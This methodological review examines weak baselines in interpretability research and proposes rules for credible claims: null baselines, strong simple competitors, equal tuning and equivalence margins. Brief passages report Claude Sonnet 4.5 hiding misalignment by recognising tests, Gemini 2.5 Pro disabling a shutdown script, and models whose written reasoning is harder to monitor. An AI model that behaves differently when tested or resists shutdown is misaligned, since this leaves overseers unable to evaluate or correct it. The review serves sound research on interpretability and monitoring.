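McGreivy and Hakim attribute weak baselines largely to researchers' freedom in designing and reporting experiments, combined with a preference for positive results, and not to bad faith alone. People who apply machine learning to science look for ways it helps and are less interested in reporting where it doesn't. Their jobs also depend on the assumption that it will be useful.

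As evidence, they compared the 76 articles in which the network outperformed a standard method with a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), a popular method that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts mentioned how the network compared with a standard method in speed or computation required, versus 8% in the PINN group.

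Part of this gap comes from how McGreivy and Hakim chose the articles. An article could enter the first group only if it compared speeds, while the PINN articles faced no such requirement. Only 7 of the 60 PINN articles compared speeds, and 5 of those 7 (71%) did so in the abstract, which is close to the other group's 80%. PINN researchers therefore rarely report speed at all. They may be hiding bad news, or they may see no need to report something that specialists already know. McGreivy and Hakim describe their case as evidence rather than proof.

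They also suggest that articles with weak baselines are more likely to get into prestigious venues and attract citations. Their own list gives this little support, since 8 of the 14 articles with strong baselines are in the more-cited half. This check is rough because older articles have had longer to collect citations, and it doesn't cover articles that journals rejected.

The evidence on incentives is even weaker for interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of explainability papers propose a new method, which is consistent with a reward for novelty but doesn't show why researchers write such papers. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. About 53% had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because it was backed by rigorous research. About 44% said they didn't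 know how to check the quality of an explanation. If most users choose this way, developers have little to gain from running a strong baseline. But the sample is small, and nobody has tested whether users' choices affect which baselines developers run.

Nobody has counted unpublished failures in interpretability. Some groups do publish negative results, including Google DeepMind's team on SAE probes and EleutherAI on anomaly detectors.

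### Proxy scores and convenient tests

Interpretability researchers seldom know what a network actually represents, so they rely on proxy scores such as explained variance. This lack of a true answer can't be the main cause of weak baselines, because they were also common in two fields where researchers have more to check their results against. Numerical methods can solve many fluid equations very accurately, and recommender researchers have records of what people chose.

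Proxy scores make a weak baseline harder to notice. One popular score in metric learning measures how well clusters of images match their true classes. On a dataset with about 20,000 classes, Musgrave and colleagues found that networks with random weights scored between 73 and 81 out of 100. A reader who assumed an untrained network would score near zero would have been badly misled.

Researchers also choose the tests, and some choices favour the new method. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested the recommender method SpectralCF on film ratings, using its developers' training and test sets, it beat every baseline by a huge margin. That test set contained far more ratings of popular films than random sampling would produce. On a new random split, SpectralCF's top 20 suggestions included 18.4% of the relevant films, and a list of the most popular films included 18.5%. The developers didn't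 explain the discrepancy when asked. Another method beat the simple baselines only on lists of 100 or more recommendations, and its developers hadn't justified using such long lists.

In these cases, the tests suited the method, but we can't tell from them whether anyone intended this. In interpretability, this can happen without any intent, as when Jørgensen and Hansen steered only with their 50 best-matched latents.

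### Theory and fast publication

Attachment to a theory is the most speculative of the proposed causes. A researcher confident that networks store features in superposition may regard PCA as obviously the wrong tool and put little effort into running it well. This is plausible, but no study has measured whether belief in superposition predicts weaker baselines. Baselines can also be neglected without a comparable theory, as nearest-neighbour methods were in recommender research.

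A theory can also make a weak result more persuasive by providing a ready explanation for an apparent gain. Musgrave and colleagues argue that if a method's gains don't exist, its developers' explanation of them must be wrong.

Interpretability researchers often publish quickly, in blog posts and preprints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses colour in its overview of methods to distinguish formally published work from work that has not been peer reviewed. Skipping peer review may let weak baselines through. For instance, reviewers prompted the ablations that made Movva and colleagues' SAE study particularly informative.

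But peer review didn't prevent weak baselines in other fields. The recommender papers came from selective conferences, and the aftershock network appeared in *Nature*. Reviewers can ask for a missing baseline, but they are less likely to notice that one in the results table was poorly tuned. Informal publication also makes correction easier, since a researcher can post a rerun in days.

Lack of expertise may be less of a problem in interpretability than in fluid dynamics. McGreivy and Hakim list it as one cause of weak baselines, because even specialists find it hard to choose a good numerical method. Anyone who trains neural networks can run logistic regression. The errors in interpretability have mostly been in the details, such as letting the SAE probe read the whole text while the ordinary probe read only the last token.

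### What is different about alignment?

Alignment researchers have their own reason to discount supervised baselines. They expect AI systems to surpass people at many tasks, and people will then be unable to label the right answers reliably. A supervised probe needs those labels, so beating it today can seem irrelevant. Burns and colleagues therefore treated logistic regression as an upper bound on CCS's performance rather than a method it had to beat.

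That reasoning applies only to probes trained on labels for the hard questions themselves. It doesn't justify neglecting PCA or random directions, which need no more labels than CCS does. Yet the near-tie between PCA and CCS got attention only after a reader pointed it out.

People will presumably still be able to label some easier questions, and a supervised probe trained on those might work on harder ones. Canavan and colleagues' probe for malicious commands, trained on simple number comparisons, worked much better on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one. Any unsupervised method should have to beat this kind of baseline, even though such uneven results mean it isn't a dependable solution.

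Alignment research may also get less correction from practical use. A shop can measure whether a recommender sells more than a list of best-sellers, and seismologists can test an aftershock model against the next earthquake. Researchers have no such check on a method for extracting what a model knows about questions nobody can answer, so a poor method could stay in use longer, though no one has measured whether this happens.

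Correction in interpretability seems to have been fairly quick so far. Burns and colleagues released CCS in December 2022, and within about a year Emmons, Roger and Farquhar's team had all published criticisms of it. In metric learning, by contrast, researchers were still citing the low scores from 2016 when Musgrave and colleagues reran the methods in 2020.

Many of the corrections in interpretability came from people with a stake in the original result. Kantamneni and Engels reversed the conclusion of their own research sprint, DeepMind's team tested SAEs it had built, and EleutherAI lowered the priority of its own work on anomaly detection. This is evidence against the idea that attachment to a theory or method keeps weak baselines in use, at least among the field's more visible groups.

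The record of corrections is weaker evidence about how many weak baselines remain, because it includes only the errors that someone found, and people are most likely to recheck famous results. McGreivy and Hakim could estimate how common weak baselines are in research on fluid equations because they tried to find every relevant article, including those with no citations. Nobody has done a similar search for interpretability research.

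## What baseline rules would make a claim of progress credible?

Weak baselines can persist for years after publication, so it would help if researchers agreed beforehand which comparisons a claim of progress needs. The errors described above suggest seven rules.

| Rule | An error it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Run a null baseline before claiming to have found structure | Judging CCS against 50% accuracy when random directions averaged 75% on some easy datasets |
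| Include the strongest simple competitor | Comparing the aftershock network with a stress measure that scored 0.58 when others scored about 0.85 |
| Test what the text alone can do | Crediting verbalisers with reading a model's knowledge when a model given only the text did as well |
| Give every method equal labels, data and tuning | Letting an SAE probe read a whole text while its rival read only the last token |
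| Remove the part said to matter | Crediting the CCS loss with accuracy that came mostly from contrast pairs |
| Use many datasets and seeds | Reporting that SAE probes cope better with wrong labels, which the test on 113 datasets didn't confirm |
| State the smallest difference worth having | Saying that random baselines "match" trained SAEs without defining a match |

The rules depend on the claim. A fair comparison with strong competing methods is enough to show that a probe is useful, but not that it has found the model's own representation of honesty.

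"A linear baseline" can mean many things, so the rule about competitors needs some detail. The earlier comparisons suggest these minimum sets:

| Task | Simple methods to include |
|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | Logistic regression and regularised LDA, reading the same tokens as the new method |
| Steering | A prompt, the difference in means, and a single vector trained with equal care |
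| Finding answers without labels | PCA on pair differences, and a probe trained on easier questions that people can label |
| Flagging anomalies | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and a mixture of normal distributions |
| Discovering themes | k-means, with the same procedure for naming the results |

The best competitor can be very simple. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector, which SAEs did not beat, came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, in effect a difference in means with one example on each side.

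That result also shows why steering needs a null baseline. Steering can have side effects, as Google DeepMind's team warns, and these might produce bad behaviour by themselves. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how much bad behaviour they produce.

Equal tuning means giving each method an equal chance of getting good settings. Researchers can give each method the same number of trials or the same amount of computing, choose among the trials on validation data, and report how many they ran. Using identical settings for every method doesn't make the tuning equal, because settings that suit a new method may suit the baseline badly.

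The text-only test has to be repeated on new models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models put less of their thinking into text, monitors that read text will get worse, and a probe's lead over them could grow even if the probe does not improve.

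Removing a part is a good test for parts of a method, such as a term in its loss, but it's less reliable for parts of a network, because other parts can often do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper, gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit (setting it to 0) doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who deleted them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which reveals A's role.

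### Which null baseline?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which involved many tests and did not correct for their number, found points in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any explanation that a method produces from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

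To guard against this, the paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised versions of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach significance at the usual 5% level. With 100, the trained network has to beat at least 96 of them to reach that level.

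The paper applies this test to linear probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, using 100 random versions of the model. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers hold no information about parts of speech, since much of this information is already present in the tokens and remains after passing through random layers.

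The sentiment result needs similar caution because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers. A larger test might have found a difference. Zhang and Bowman's study of untrained networks had shown how much the amount of labelled data can change such a comparison.

Researchers need different nulls to test different claims. A third experiment in the paper kept the trained token embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised everything after them. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes after the random layers explained about 38%. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. The later layers had therefore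 learned something about location, but much of the information available to the probe was already in the embeddings.

Some nulls can't test some claims at all. The paper's list of options includes rotating the activations at random. If R is the rotation, then

(Rw)ᵀ(Rx) = wᵀx

so a linear probe can rotate its direction w to match and get exactly the same score as before. A random rotation is useless as a null for that probe. It works for claims about individual coordinates, because it mixes them together.

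These checks take little compute for methods applied to a finished network. Several need one pass through the model or less, and none requires retraining the network. SAEs need more compute because researchers have to train a new one for each null. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took 12 hours of processor time each, so 20 nulls would take 240 hours.

### How to claim a tie

A difference between two methods can be non-significant just because the test was too small, so non-significance doesn't establish a tie. To claim a tie, researchers first have to state the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, they can call the methods equivalent.

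Suppose a new probe beats logistic regression by an average of 0.012 AUROC, the gains have a standard deviation of 0.04 across datasets, and a gain below 0.02 wouldn't justify switching. The 95% interval for the average gain is

0.012 ± t × 0.04 / √n

where n is the number of datasets and t is a constant close to 2.

| Datasets | 95% interval | p-value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.007 to 0.031 | 0.20 | The gain could be zero or large enough to matter |
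| 113 | 0.0045 to 0.0195 | 0.002 | The gain is real but too small to matter |

The average gain is the same with 20 datasets as with 113, but someone who looked only at significance would be misled both times. The two methods would appear to tie with 20 datasets, and the new probe would appear worth adopting with 113.

The second interval barely fits inside the margin. With this average and spread, showing equivalence takes at least 99 datasets. If the average gain had been exactly zero, 18 would have been enough. The conventional equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is a little less demanding. Someone who claims only that logistic regression is good enough can ignore the lower end of the interval, because that claim holds even if the new probe is much worse.

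These calculations assume that the datasets are independent, but benchmark datasets often share sources. Suppose the 113 datasets come in groups of five, and the gains within a group have a correlation of 0.3. They then carry about as much information as 51 independent datasets, and the interval widens to roughly 0.001 to 0.023. The wider interval crosses the margin, so the researchers could no longer claim a tie.

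Two methods that tie on average can also differ on individual datasets. If the gains in the example follow a normal distribution, the new probe scores at least 0.02 higher on 42% of datasets and at least 0.02 lower on 21%. Some of that spread is measurement noise. The rest is useful only if researchers can tell beforehand which method to use on which dataset. The quiver-of-arrows procedure tests whether they can.

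Before they see the results, researchers should choose the margin by which a method must beat the baseline. The right margin depends on the use. A 0.02 gain in AUROC removes 7% of ranking errors when the baseline is 0.70, but two thirds of them when it is 0.97. For a monitor, it may be better to define the margin as how many fewer cases it must miss at a fixed false alarm rate.

The margin also has to be smaller than the disputed advantage. CCS beat prompting by 4 points on average, so a researcher using a 5-point margin could declare those two methods equivalent too.

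Even the near-tie between CCS and PCA fails this test. CCS scored 1.1 points higher on average, but the difference ranged from −3.6 to 3.3 points across the five models. If we treat those models as a sample, the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 4.5 points. With a margin of 2 points, that doesn't establish that PCA is as good as CCS. (An analysis of the ten datasets separately might narrow the interval.)

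The interval doesn't establish that the CCS loss helps either, which is the bigger problem for the original explanation. Researchers who credit a component with a result need to show that it contributes. A critic can say they haven't shown this just by pointing out that the interval includes zero. The stronger claim that any contribution is too small to matter requires an equivalence test.

### What have others proposed?

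Several groups have published standards of their own, and they differ mainly in what they want a result compared with.

| Proposal | Required comparison | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Three SAEs with random parts | New SAE designs, when researchers use standard scores as evidence of real features |
| Google DeepMind | The simplest existing methods | Work whose contribution is a method |
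| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Randomised networks, shuffled labels or similar nulls | Claims that test a hypothesis |
| Lee and colleagues | None specified | Interpretability claims used to evaluate models |

Korznikov and colleagues offer the most specific protocol. Researchers train the three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, then score all four on whatever metrics they use to argue that the SAE's features are real. They repeat this with several seeds where feasible and compare the SAE with the baselines separately on each metric. The baselines add about 36 hours per seed.

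The protocol only partly meets two of the seven rules. It doesn't specify how large a gap has to be to count, and its identical settings may favour the new design. If they do, a tie by a frozen baseline is more convincing, but a win by the new design may be partly due to the settings.

Google DeepMind's team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, after which the model always complied, and they used no more elaborate method.

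The team does not object to complex methods that work, but it reports that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. It also says its progress on SAEs in 2024 was slower because it judged them by reconstruction and sparsity instead of by tasks.

A method needs to be compared with both simple methods and random ones, because neither comparison can replace the other. An SAE that beats its frozen baselines might still perform worse than prompting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test of usefulness with no null can still produce a spurious result. The paper also stresses, more than the other proposals do, that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

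Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility, while probing meets that standard and gets a "maybe" on the other two.

These standards are useful, but a claim could meet all of them and still need a baseline. One example is the claim that a linear probe can read sentiment from a certain layer of BERT. A test could prove it wrong, other researchers could reproduce it, and it predicts results on new reviews. But probes did about as well on the random versions of BERT, so the claim is weak evidence of what BERT learned.

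Lee and colleagues' translation example shows how a prediction can separate two explanations. Suppose that every doctor in a model's training data is male, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word for "doctor". The neuron might represent doctors or men, and the two explanations have different implications for bias. Testing the neuron on sentences about men who aren't doctors would distinguish them, because only a neuron that represents men should be active on those sentences.

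### What do conferences require?

Researchers who submit to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, fill in a checklist, and Korznikov and colleagues include theirs in their paper. It covers several of the seven rules in part:

- Experiments behind the main claims should come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests.
- Researchers should explain how they chose their settings.
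- They should provide scripts that reproduce the results for both the new method and the baselines.
- They should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts.

The checklist does not require a baseline or an explanation of why the chosen one is strong. Readers could detect unequal tuning from the disclosure of extra computing, but only if researchers broke it down by method.

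The answers are also open to interpretation. Korznikov and colleagues answered "yes" to the question about error bars, although their main interpretability score comes from a single run.

Practice shows some signs of change. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards work with more immediate practical uses, which is easier to compare with simple methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Agents that used the method beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark, and the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

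One paper can't establish a trend, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the field's standards as still evolving.

### Objections to strict rules

Strict rules could lead researchers to abandon new methods too early. A new method often performs badly until people learn how to use it, while older methods have had years of refinement. Anyone who dropped the trained steering vector after its first AxBench scores, for example, would have missed how well it did after better training.

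A broader version of this objection concerns research without a defined goal. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Google DeepMind's team reports a related view from Jack Lindsey, who finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but less so during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. After a month or two, the researchers found that the first principal component of their data seemed to represent it. They then turned the finding into testable questions, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak.

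These are good reasons to exempt exploration, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does. Google DeepMind's team aims to limit exploration to about two weeks before researchers look for a task that could confirm their findings. The assistant project would have exceeded that limit. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can explore more freely because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue.

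The seven rules apply to claims, so they don't have to restrict exploration. Researchers can publish a promising method that loses to PCA, provided they include the comparison and don't claim progress on that task. But if reviewers rejected every method that lost, the rules would restrict exploration, as critics fear, and researchers would have a stronger reason to choose weak baselines.

Another objection is that researchers can game any benchmark. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways in which success on a test could differ from success at the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, objects that this doesn't explain how researchers would notice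 when a test no longer measured progress toward the goal.

Baselines give only partial protection. If a simple text search for admissions does as well as the lie detector, the test is too easy. Even if the detector does better, the test could still be measuring the wrong thing. Fresh tests help more. For example, the recommender SpectralCF lost its lead on a new split of the same data. But fresh tests take a lot of work to make, and researchers who study deception may not know which cases a realistic test should include.

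The last objection is that understanding is worth having even if it doesn't raise a score. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and better metrics end up prioritizing the metrics. It cites natural language autoencoders as a method that achieves neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the model writing the description can make things up.

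Google DeepMind's team partly accepts the distinction. It considers baselines crucial when research contributes a method, but when research contributes understanding, it mainly wants researchers to derive a nontrivial prediction and test it. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

It is reasonable to relax the rule about competitors here, since an explanation can be correct without being the best way to change a model's behaviour. The null baseline is still necessary, because if removing a random direction made the model comply just as often, the prediction would have come true without supporting the explanation.
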